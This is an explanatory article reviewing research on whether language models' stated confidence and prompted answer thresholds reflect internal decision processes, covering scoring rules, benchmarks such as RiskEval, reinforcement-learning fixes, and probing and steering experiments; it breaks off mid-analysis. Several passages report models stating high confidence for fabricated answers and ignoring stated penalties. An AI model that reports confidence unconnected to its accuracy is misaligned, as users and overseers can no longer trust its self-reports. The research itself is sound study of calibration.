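# Do stated thresholds and stated confidence reflect a language model's internal decision process?

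## What is the question, and how can it be tested?

A user can tell a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to "answer only if you are more than 70% confident". The user can also ask how confident the model is and get a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Both requests assume that the model has some estimate of its chance of being right, but it may not have one. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, so it can produce a refusal or a confidence figure that suits the prompt without using any such estimate. Most commercial models do not show their internal probabilities, so users often have only the model's own statement to rely on.

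A model *abstains* when it declines to answer, either by choosing a "no answer" option or by writing "I don't know". If the prompt tells the model to answer only when it is at least 70% confident, 70% is the *stated threshold*. A model still abstains on some questions when the prompt gives no number, and an experimenter can use its record to infer an *implicit threshold*, the confidence level at which it abstains half the time. A model's *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbal confidence, is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is.

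A scoring rule can give a stated threshold an exact meaning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, include the instruction "Answer only if you are > t confident" and penalize mistakes. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 70%, a wrong answer loses about 2.33 points, so answering gains a third of a point on average when the chance of being right is 80% and loses a third of a point when it is 60%.

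### One prompt, three questions

If the model's behaviour follows the stated threshold, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should make the model abstain more often, and the answers it still gives should be right more often.

The question is whether a language model's choice to answer or abstain follows the confidence it already had. To test this, an experimenter has to measure the model's confidence beforehand, in a prompt with no threshold and no option to abstain, and then check whether the model later declines the questions on which its confidence was low.

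The question is whether a language model's stated threshold and confidence depend on the same internal state as its decision to answer or decline. A model might decline exactly the questions it is unsure of and still produce its confidence figures through a different process. Even if the report and the decision share an internal state, the report need not cause the decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues for a shared state but explicitly does not claim that the report causes the decision.

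A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, and measuring how often a model abstains, though easiest, does not answer any of them. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This high rate did not show that the models were following the threshold. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate had little room to rise from that level, but it did not rise with the threshold without the added line either.

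On Moon's analysis, a model follows a threshold only if abstaining is an available reply, it applies the threshold to a probability of being right, and it has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it. We can also test whether it follows thresholds without access to that estimate. If the model declines a question at a 50% threshold and its beliefs stay fixed, it must also decline the question at 90%.

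### The comparison account and its rivals

On the *comparison account*, the model forms a confidence in its answer, compares it with a threshold, and answers or abstains accordingly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) state this account most fully, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They work at Google DeepMind, as do most of the researchers who produced the direct evidence on this question. They give the probability of abstaining as σ((T − C)/τ), where C is the confidence, T is the threshold, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The policy temperature, τ, sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. If T is 70 and τ is 10, both in percentage points, the model abstains about 73% of the time when its confidence is 60, half the time when it is 70, and about 12% of the time when it is 90.

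The account predicts that higher confidence offsets a higher threshold. It also predicts that an intervention that lowers confidence without changing the prompt will make the model abstain more. The account describes what the model computes, and Kumaran and colleagues make no claim about how the parts of a network carry out that computation.

The rival explanations, called *surface accounts*, are that the wording of the prompt or the question produces the same behaviour, without the model using any estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

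In the simplest alternative to the comparison account, a threshold of "90%" prompts more caution than "50%" and makes the model more likely to abstain by the same amount on every question. Abstention would then rise with the threshold, as the comparison account also predicts. But the model would decline the same share of questions it can answer correctly as of those it can't, so accuracy on the remaining answers would not change as the threshold rose. Confidence measured earlier would not improve predictions of abstention based on the threshold alone.

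An explanation based on surface features of the question is harder to rule out. Models tend to get questions about obscure people or exact dates wrong, and a model could have learned to decline questions of that kind. Its abstentions would then line up with its confidence because both vary with the topic. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) shows that many benchmarks for predicting a model's false statements let a predictor succeed using the question alone. When that effect was controlled for, the part of the predictive success due to the model's own awareness was substantially smaller than earlier work had reported.

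To separate the question-feature account from comparison, an experimenter must change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same. Reordering the answer options does this. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each multiple-choice question 20 times with the options reshuffled, and used the share of right answers as the measure of difficulty. The model's confidence on one ordering can differ from that average. If confidence still predicts abstention when difficulty is held constant, difficulty doesn't fully explain abstention. They also controlled for how easily a search turned up relevant text, and for ten numerical summaries of the question's meaning. Confidence still predicted abstention with these controls in place, which weakens the question-feature account. It doesn't rule that account out, because the controls cover only the features the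 researchers measured.

The remaining surface account is that a model asked for its confidence produces a number that would look plausible next to the question and answer, much as it produces any other text. If so, the number should change with the wording of the request and with how fluent or familiar the answer looks, and it should be connected to the decision to abstain only through the visible text.

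Knowing when the model computes its confidence would only partly answer this question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a "just-in-time" hypothesis, in which the model computes confidence only when asked for it, with "cached retrieval", in which it computes confidence while producing the answer and stores it for later. Finding a stored confidence would count against the idea that the model merely composes its stated confidence on request. Finding that the model computes confidence only when asked would not confirm that idea, because the model might still assess its answer properly at that point.

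### Measuring confidence

At each step a language model assigns a score, the *logit*, to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a question has four options with logits 8, 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 2,981, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the top option has a probability of 2,981/3,044, or about 0.98.

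A model that gives its chosen options a probability of 0.98 may be right much less often than that. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that dividing all the logits by a single number, the temperature, before applying the softmax usually brings such probabilities close to the model's actual accuracy. With a temperature of 4.1, the four logits become 1.95, 0.98, 0.49 and 0, and the top option's probability falls to about 0.57. The options keep their order, so the model's answer does not change. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the value of 4.1 for GPT-4o on 1,000 questions kept apart from the main experiment. A model's *token-probability confidence* is the probability of its chosen answer token, usually after such rescaling.

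To measure stated confidence, the same experimenters showed the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer in a new prompt. They asked it to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

A confidence measure is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy in the long run, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. If a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 35 right, and 50 at confidence 0.6 and gets 30 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.046 after rescaling.

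Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and GPT-4o's token-probability confidence scored 0.90. The AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts whether a model will answer a question, by comparing answered questions with declined ones.

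A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that put 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but it would be far too confident if half its answers were wrong. The opposite happened when Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to state better confidence figures. In two of three training runs, the model ended up stating 29% for nearly every answer. Its average bias shrank, but its AUROC was 0.29 below that of the signal it was trained on.

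An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to receive higher confidence than correct ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports values between 0.28 and 0.36 for stated confidence in four model families, which gave moderate confidence for correct answers and high confidence for fabrications. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72, so the stated confidence does carry information about correctness, but it can't be read as the chance of being right.

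Kumaran and colleagues describe AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling. This is exactly true with two answer options, where confidence depends only on the gap between two logits. With four options, scaling can reverse which of two questions has the higher confidence, and this can change AUROC. For example, logits of 20, 18, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, while logits of 3.2, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.89. After dividing the logits by a temperature of 4.1, the top probabilities are 0.61 and 0.42.

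### Looking inside the model

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model's report and its decision share an internal state. For open models, researchers can also read and alter the activations, the numbers a network computes to produce an output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token position has a vector of several thousand numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and layers pass information to later layers only through it.

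A *linear probe* is a simple regression or classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the confidence the model will state, from those vectors. If it predicts well on questions outside its training set, the vectors contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information the probe reads, so changing that information may not change the model's behavior. For example, activations may reveal that a question is about an obscure footballer, and a probe can use that to predict the model's confidence fairly well, even if no later layer uses it to estimate confidence. The information may also sit at a position that no later layer reads.

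To show use, an experimenter has to change the activations and watch the output. In *steering*, one averages the activations over high-confidence trials and over low-confidence trials, takes the difference as a direction, and adds it to the residual stream during a new run. If the direction carries confidence that the model acts on, adding it should reduce abstention and subtracting it should increase abstention. The difficulty is that a push can do several things at once. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026)

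 reports that steered models became somewhat readier to affirm unusual claims about their own internal states, including false ones. A steering result therefore needs control questions on which confidence should make no difference.

*Patching* replaces activations in one run with activations recorded in another. To study stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues first overwrote the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, to remove the information about what the model had answered. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. If the confidence report recovers, that position holds enough information to drive it. Overwriting only that position with an average tests whether the report needs it.

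Neither test rules out that the position stores the answer itself and that the model works out its confidence from that answer. To check this, the experimenters swapped activations between questions. They inserted an activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, then compared the effect with that of inserting an activation from another high-confidence question. Both swaps bring in content from another question, so a larger drop in stated confidence after the low-confidence swap suggests that the position stores confidence. Neighbouring positions serve as a further control.

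### First-order and second-order confidence

Even if a language model uses a confidence signal, it may have more than one. Fleming and Daw (2017) offer a psychological framework for this in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. They consider a person who judges whether a stimulus moves left or right and then rates their confidence in that judgement. One internal variable drives the choice and another drives the confidence, and their models differ in how the two variables relate.

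In a *first-order* model, the same variable determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Suppose the evidence is a number that averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The person chooses "right" if the number is positive and "left" if it is negative. By Bayes' rule, the choice has a 0.73 probability of being correct whether the evidence is 0.5 or −0.5. Evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice, so confidence can never fall below 0.5 and the person cannot notice a mistake.

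In a *post-decisional* model, more evidence arrives after the choice. If a person has chosen "right" on evidence of 0.5 and a new sample of −1.5 arrives, the total is −1 and the probability that "right" was correct drops to 0.12. In a *second-order* model, the decision and confidence variables are separate and only partly correlated. The person rates the choice much as they would rate somebody else's, using the available evidence and the action itself to infer what state the decider was in. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 0.7 even when the confidence variable favoured neither side, because the calculation included the fact that the model's choices were usually right. Experiments on people partly support this account. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two in which ratings tracked performance better once information about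 the person's own response was available. Overall confidence fell in only one of them, although the second-order model predicts that it should fall.

On the first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. On the second-order account, the model evaluates its answer using partly independent information. Error detection does not settle which account is right, because post-decisional models also allow for it. The lower limit of 0.5 on first-order confidence also applies only to two-way choices. With four options, the most probable one can have a probability as low as 0.25, so a confidence of 0.4 need not mean that the model has detected an error.

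Calibration cannot settle the question either, because a score may predict correctness well without measuring evidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific pattern in the difference between the logits of two answers. If that difference reflects noisy internal evidence, it should grow as the task gets easier when the model is right and shrink when the model is wrong, since an error on an easy item happens only when the evidence barely favours the wrong answer. They found this pattern on simple visual judgements in four models, except on one task in one model, where the error curve was flat. They also found it when two of the models compared city populations. On harder questions about blurred scenes, the difference did not shrink on errors as the task got easier, and they leave open whether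 the signal differs there or their assumptions about the evidence no longer hold.

The pattern supports reading token probabilities as evidence about the answer. It provides little evidence about whether a second signal exists, because first-order, post-decisional and second-order models all produced it in Fleming and Daw's simulations. Stronger evidence would be stated confidence that predicts abstention even after controlling for token-probability confidence. A language model asked to rate its answer has that answer as text in its context, so one ingredient of second-order evaluation is present by design. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that text and whether its decision to abstain draws on the resulting evaluation.

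## Do models act on a stated penalty for wrong answers?

A prompt can encourage caution by including a penalty for wrong answers instead of a confidence threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* pairs a threshold of t with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a penalty of λ points therefore implies a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). Penalties of 1, 10 and 100 points imply thresholds of 50%, 91% and 99%.

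The instruction in that paper gives the model both the threshold and the penalty. If a prompt gives only the penalty, the model has to work out the threshold itself or directly compare the expected scores for answering and abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues found models that abstain more when the prompt states a higher threshold. In the main test that gave only penalties, models barely responded to them.

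### The RiskEval test

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval and ran it on ten models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini), three from Google, one from Meta, and three open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two of which reason at length before answering. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt gave the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100, but not the threshold this implied, and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence.

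The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, although a larger penalty should make them answer less often. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, which is appropriate because the penalty does not change the chance that an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues compared the model's decisions with those of an agent that takes the model's stated confidence as correct and maximizes its expected score. *Policy consistency* is the share of decisions on which the two agree. *Regret* is the expected score the model gives up when its decision differs from the agent's. If the penalty λ is 10 and the model answers with a stated confidence of 67%, its expected score is −2.63 points, compared with 0 for abstaining. Dividing the regret of 2.63 by 1 + λ gives a normalized regret of 0.24, which is the gap between the stated 67% and the 91% confidence required to justify answering.

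On Humanity's Last Exam, policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5, then dropped abruptly, ranging from 12% to 62% across the models at penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that answers every question would produce the same drop. A penalty of 5 implies a confidence threshold of 83%, and several of the models stated an average confidence of 85% to 93%, so answering was usually the right choice by their own figures. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is higher than many of those figures, so answering every question becomes a mistake.

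The experimenters then decided for the models when to abstain, keeping each answer only if the model's stated confidence in it reached λ/(1 + λ) and otherwise counting it as an abstention. The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
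|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Every score improves, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence signals but fail to act on them. The improvement is weaker evidence that the signals are useful than it looks, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which beats every figure in the last column. GPT-5-nano does best under the rule and states the lowest confidence, so the rule makes it abstain most. On GPQA at the same penalties, the rule raises GPT-5-mini's score from −0.18 to 0.01, barely above the score for total abstention. Most of the gain at high penalties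 therefore comes from abstaining more, regardless of which questions the rule selects.

The second half of the claim holds. A model doesn't need a precise estimate of its own reliability to work out that it should rarely answer a very hard question when a wrong answer loses 100 points.

### Paying a model to abstain

A scoring rule can also reward abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns γ points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds (λ + γ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and γ = 0.4, that threshold is 70%.

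Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced payoffs of this kind to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. When the model abstained, they asked again and made it guess, to see whether its answer would have been wrong. With payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, the model abstained on 48% of the questions it would have answered wrongly.

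Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the implied confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%. With the larger penalty, GPT-5 mini abstained on 47% of the questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly, slightly less than with the smaller one. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share to 78%. So the model responded to the reward for abstaining but hardly to the size of the penalty, although increasing either raises the threshold.

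The model's response to the reward did not follow the arithmetic either. When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, abstaining always scores higher, yet the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. A reward of 100 for a right answer lowers the threshold for answering to about a 1.4% chance of being right, yet the model still withheld 40% of the answers that would have been wrong. A large number attached to "I don't know" may work as a cue to abstain, as a surface account would predict. But the model withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones, so the cue alone does not explain which questions it declined. It may have used an estimate of its chance of being right, or features of the questions that are associated with errors.

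Other changes to the wording affected how often GPT-5 mini answered, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Zong and colleagues added five general principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence, the share of questions it answered fell from 68% to 56%. Removing the request for a confidence figure cut the share from 56% to 25%. A low figure may let the model express doubt while still answering. If so, asking for a confidence figure may also have helped keep abstention low in RiskEval.

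### Why penalties might fail where thresholds work

The simplest explanation, that models can apply a threshold but don't derive one from a penalty, would account for RiskEval but not for three other results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, told the open model Qwen3-14B to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeded a given figure. Raising the figure from 60% to 95% reduced the share of 200 trivia questions it answered from 78% to 75%, and the error rate among its answers from 44% to 43%. Moon's small models also ignored explicit thresholds. GPT-5 mini, however, responded to a reward for abstaining, which takes the same kind of calculation as a penalty.

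The answer format may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with abstention as one of the choices, whereas RiskEval asked for answers in the model's own words. The models also failed to adjust on GPQA, whose questions are multiple choice, so providing answer options is not enough. But "ABSTAIN" appeared in the scoring rule, not among the listed options, so these results don't show whether the models would have adjusted if it had been listed.

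RiskEval gives some evidence that the models did not simply overlook the chance to abstain. When a second version of the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide, and to reply "ABSTAIN" to avoid the penalty if they were not confident enough, abstention, regret and policy consistency barely changed. In the trivia experiment, Qwen3-14B responded little to the threshold even though the prompt included a worked example in which the right reply was "IDK". Making abstention prominent can change how often a model abstains, as Moon's added line did, but in these experiments it did not make abstention depend on the stakes.

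Wang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may be a poor measure of what the model acts on. GPT-5-nano's results on GSM8K support this. Its stated confidence averaged about 81%, so at penalties of 10 or more, the rule called for abstaining almost every time. The model answered anyway and earned a slightly positive score, which requires more than 90% of its answers to be right. Its decisions were better than its stated confidence implied, and applying the rule lowered its score a little.

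Zong and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They scored selection as the share of would-be errors withheld minus the share of would-be right answers withheld, so 1 is perfect selection and 0 is no selection. Under the full prompt, which included payoffs and principles, the model's own choices scored 0.49. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, scored 0.28. For GPT-5 mini, the model's own choices scored 0.44 and selection by stated confidence scored 0.48. Stated confidence is therefore a better guide to the decision in some models than in others.

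A poor measure of a model's confidence can make its policy consistency look worse than it is, but cannot easily explain a flat abstention rate. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. A model that compared its confidence with this threshold would abstain more as the penalty rose, unless it was almost certain of nearly all its answers. Behaviour alone can't rule out such extreme overconfidence, though it would be surprising on questions this hard.

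The remaining explanation is that training rewards answering. Ordinary tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. A model that learned to guess this way could keep guessing when a prompt states a penalty, which fits the flat rates in RiskEval. This habit alone does not explain why some models respond to thresholds. An experimenter could distinguish the habit from trouble deriving a threshold by giving one model the same questions with "a wrong answer loses 10 points" and with "answer only if you are more than 91% confident". If the model responded only to the second prompt, it would have trouble with the derivation, and if it responded to neither, it might have learned to answer regardless.

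### Training a model to follow the threshold

If a habit of answering keeps models from acting on the penalty, training them with a different reward should weaken that habit. The experiments use *reinforcement learning*, which samples several replies from a model, scores them and makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model by putting the instruction from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* into each prompt, with a random threshold, and scoring the replies by the stated rule. The model abstained at much the same rate whatever the threshold. It even declined questions at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

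*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm takes the scores of several replies to the same prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose six of eight replies are right and two are wrong. Right and wrong replies score 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. After the division, each right reply gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73 at both thresholds, so the larger penalty doesn't change how training adjusts the model. The same happens in any group with only two distinct scores, and groups with three were rare.

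Without the division, the adjusted scores are +0.5 and −1.5 at 50%, and +2.5 and −7.5 at 90%. The scores still differ between thresholds, but penalties for very high thresholds can now dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrank the scores at high thresholds as training went on, without changing which decision is best.

Their 4-billion-parameter model did learn to respond to different thresholds. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped again. This comparison is good evidence for their diagnosis, although they trained each version only once.

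The same analysis helps explain a weaker result. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a score of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the threshold. They did not divide by the standard deviation, but if all the sampled replies are answers, changing t shifts every score by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift. One variant that He and colleagues tested used this scoring throughout training, and the resulting model did not distinguish thresholds either.

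Training Qwen3-14B with a reward that followed the threshold requested in the prompt made it more cautious. The share of trivia questions it answered fell from 79% to 28%, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. But the share still depended little on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced it by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control model trained with the penalty fixed at the 75% level regardless of the prompt. Tying the reward to the threshold raised the average score in two of three training runs and lowered it in the third, so the experiment does not establish a benefit.

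The alternative is to train the model's stated confidence and apply the threshold from outside. Wu and colleagues tried this after their first attempt failed. They rewarded the model with 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is its stated confidence. If its true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c equals q. On 100 hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.72 before training to 0.90 afterwards. A program then kept or withheld each answer by comparing c with the threshold. This can produce reliable behaviour, but it gives no evidence that the model would apply the threshold itself, because the program makes the comparison.

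### Does the training carry over?

A model trained to follow stated thresholds can also follow thresholds it was not trained on. He et al. trained a model on thresholds up to 90%, then tested it on competition mathematics problems, raising the threshold one percentage point at a time up to 95%. Abstention rose fairly smoothly, including above 90%, and wrong answers fell much faster than right ones. A model that had memorized how cautious to be at a few thresholds would not behave this way.

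Meeting the target accuracy is harder on tasks unlike those used in training. He et al. trained models on mathematics and on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, then tested their recall of obscure facts with SimpleQA-Verified. Averaged over the thresholds, the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter model's answers was 37 percentage points below the target. This implies that roughly 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with 8% when it had to answer everything. The model abstained more than one trained only for correctness, but was hardly better at choosing which questions to decline.

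Trained confidence figures also transfer only partly to new subjects. Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone and then tested it on SimpleQA, the earlier version of that benchmark. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so the figures became better at ranking answers. But the model got only 6% of the questions right and remained far too confident. With a threshold of 50%, the outside rule chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, while always abstaining would have been correct on 94%. The model's ability to rank answers transferred better than its calibration, which a fixed threshold depends on.

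Terven and colleagues had the same problem with a separate scoring model, which they used to decide whether to release Qwen3-14B's answers. The scoring model improved results on trivia questions like those it was trained on. But on a second set of factual questions, the average score was −0.012, just below the 0 earned by abstaining on every question.

### When the model writes the comparison out

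A reasoning model can follow the comparison account in visible text by writing out its confidence, comparing it with the threshold, and then acting. He and colleagues encouraged this by prompting the model to work through the problem, assess its confidence, and then give either an answer or "I am not sure."

Reasoning did not lead models to act on the stated penalty in RiskEval. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2 stated lower and better calibrated confidence with reasoning than without it, with a calibration error of 0.47 instead of 0.74. Yet its decisions followed the abstention rule less often, at 12% compared with 18%. Its lower stated confidence meant that it should have abstained more under the rule, and it did not abstain enough.

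Some evidence suggests that the trained models' decisions depend on how well they can solve the problem. When He and colleagues gave their larger model four times as much room for text, in training and in testing, its accuracy on competition problems rose from 27% to 39%. The version with more room also abstained less at a 90% threshold on a separate set of mathematics problems. This would be expected if the model answers when it is likely to be right, though the two versions came from separate training runs.

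Even if a trace correctly compares the model's stated confidence with the threshold, the mechanism remains uncertain. The written figure might determine the action, or the model might choose an answer first and then write a figure that justifies it. An experimenter could test this by changing "60% confident" to "95% confident" mid-trace, leaving the rest of the reasoning alone and letting the model continue. If the figure affects the action, the model should switch from abstaining to answering at a 90% threshold but answer either way at a 50% threshold. He and colleagues did not run this test. They measured abstention rates over whole benchmarks and say their analysis does not assume a single underlying confidence for each question.

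All ten models in RiskEval date from 2025. Zong and colleagues tested the newest model in these prompting experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from March 2026, on PopQA. It responded only weakly to announced payoffs and improved most when they added the general principles.

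## Does changing internal confidence change whether the model answers?

Confidence measured beforehand can predict which questions a model declines even if it doesn't influence the decision, for instance because both depend on the topic. To test whether confidence affects the decision, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, while keeping the question and prompt the same.

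The intervention strongly affected how often the model abstained. It is less clear that the intervention worked by changing confidence, because the researchers used the probability of the abstain option both to build the intervention and to measure its effect on confidence.

### Building the steering vector

The experimenters gave the model questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, "5", for declining. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct answer. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its choice.

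For each question they calculated a *confidence margin*, the calibrated probability of the most probable answer minus the probability of the abstain option. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, so that the contrast would reflect confidence and not performance. They picked 25 of the 75 questions with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest. They balanced the answer numbers so that none made up more than 28% of either group.

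In the high-margin group, the most probable answer had an average probability of 0.64 and the abstain option 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model had come close to abstaining on those questions.

At each layer, the experimenters subtracted the mean activation of the low-margin group from that of the high-margin group to get a vector. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream at that layer and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, so the largest change was 6% of that length. They added the vector for "high-confidence" steering and subtracted it for "low-confidence" steering. They ran the model on 500 questions not used to build the vectors, steering one layer at a time.

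### The effect on abstention and accuracy

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. The rate fell steadily as the steering strength rose from −2 to +2, and the effect was largest at layer 31, halfway through the network. The steering vector must carry something that matters for the decision, because if it had merely disrupted the network, adding and subtracting it would probably have changed abstention in the same direction.

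Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% across the same range. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a mild trade-off between answering more questions and getting them right. The comparison account predicts a fall, since a model whose confidence rises on every question starts to answer the ones it was least sure of.

However, accuracy on the answered questions fell only a little for such a large change in abstention. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got about 20% of all questions right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got about 50% right. About half of the extra answers were therefore right, not far below the 59% for answers given under low-confidence steering.

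The steered Gemma model was right 59% of the time when it answered only a third of the questions. It should have done better if it was declining its least confident answers first. The researchers report two AUROC values, 0.81 and 0.63, for how well Gemma's token-probability confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Even at 0.63, the most confident third of its answers should be right about 67% of the time, assuming the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The steered model's accuracy was closer to the roughly 55% expected from a random third, which was the model's accuracy when it had to answer everything.

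We would expect this if steering mainly made the model more willing to decline any question. But the vector may also have affected some questions more than others, or changed which answer the model chose. Plotting how often the model abstains under steering against its confidence before steering would help separate these possibilities. If steering shifts confidence by a similar amount on every question, the curve should move sideways without changing shape.

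### Did steering change confidence or the threshold?

In the comparison account's formula, the chance of abstaining depends only on the difference between the threshold T and the confidence C. Gemma's behaviour without steering fits an implicit threshold of about 38% and a policy temperature of 18 points. With those values, the model abstains 47% of the time when its confidence is 40%. Raising its confidence by 10 points reduces this to 34%, and so does lowering the threshold by 10 points. We therefore cannot tell from the abstention rate alone whether steering changed the confidence or the threshold.

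Kumaran and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to separate them. This method estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through a mediator, a variable that the intervention also changes. They used two mediators.

The *net confidence shift* is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability, both measured against the same question without steering. If the best answer gains 0.10 and the abstain option loses 0.05, the shift is 0.15.

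The *policy shift* is meant to measure a change in the decision rule. The researchers fitted a curve for how often the model abstained at each level of confidence in its best answer, once without steering and once with it. The policy shift for a question is the steered curve minus the unsteered curve at the model's confidence on that question. If the model abstained 30% of the time at a confidence of 0.4 without steering and 25% of the time with it, the policy shift would be −0.05.

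The analysis uses the log odds of abstaining, which is the logarithm of the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering. Each unit of steering strength lowered the log odds by 0.82, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. A four-unit increase therefore reduces the odds from about 2 to 0.075, matching the drop in the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The table shows how the analysis divides up this effect.

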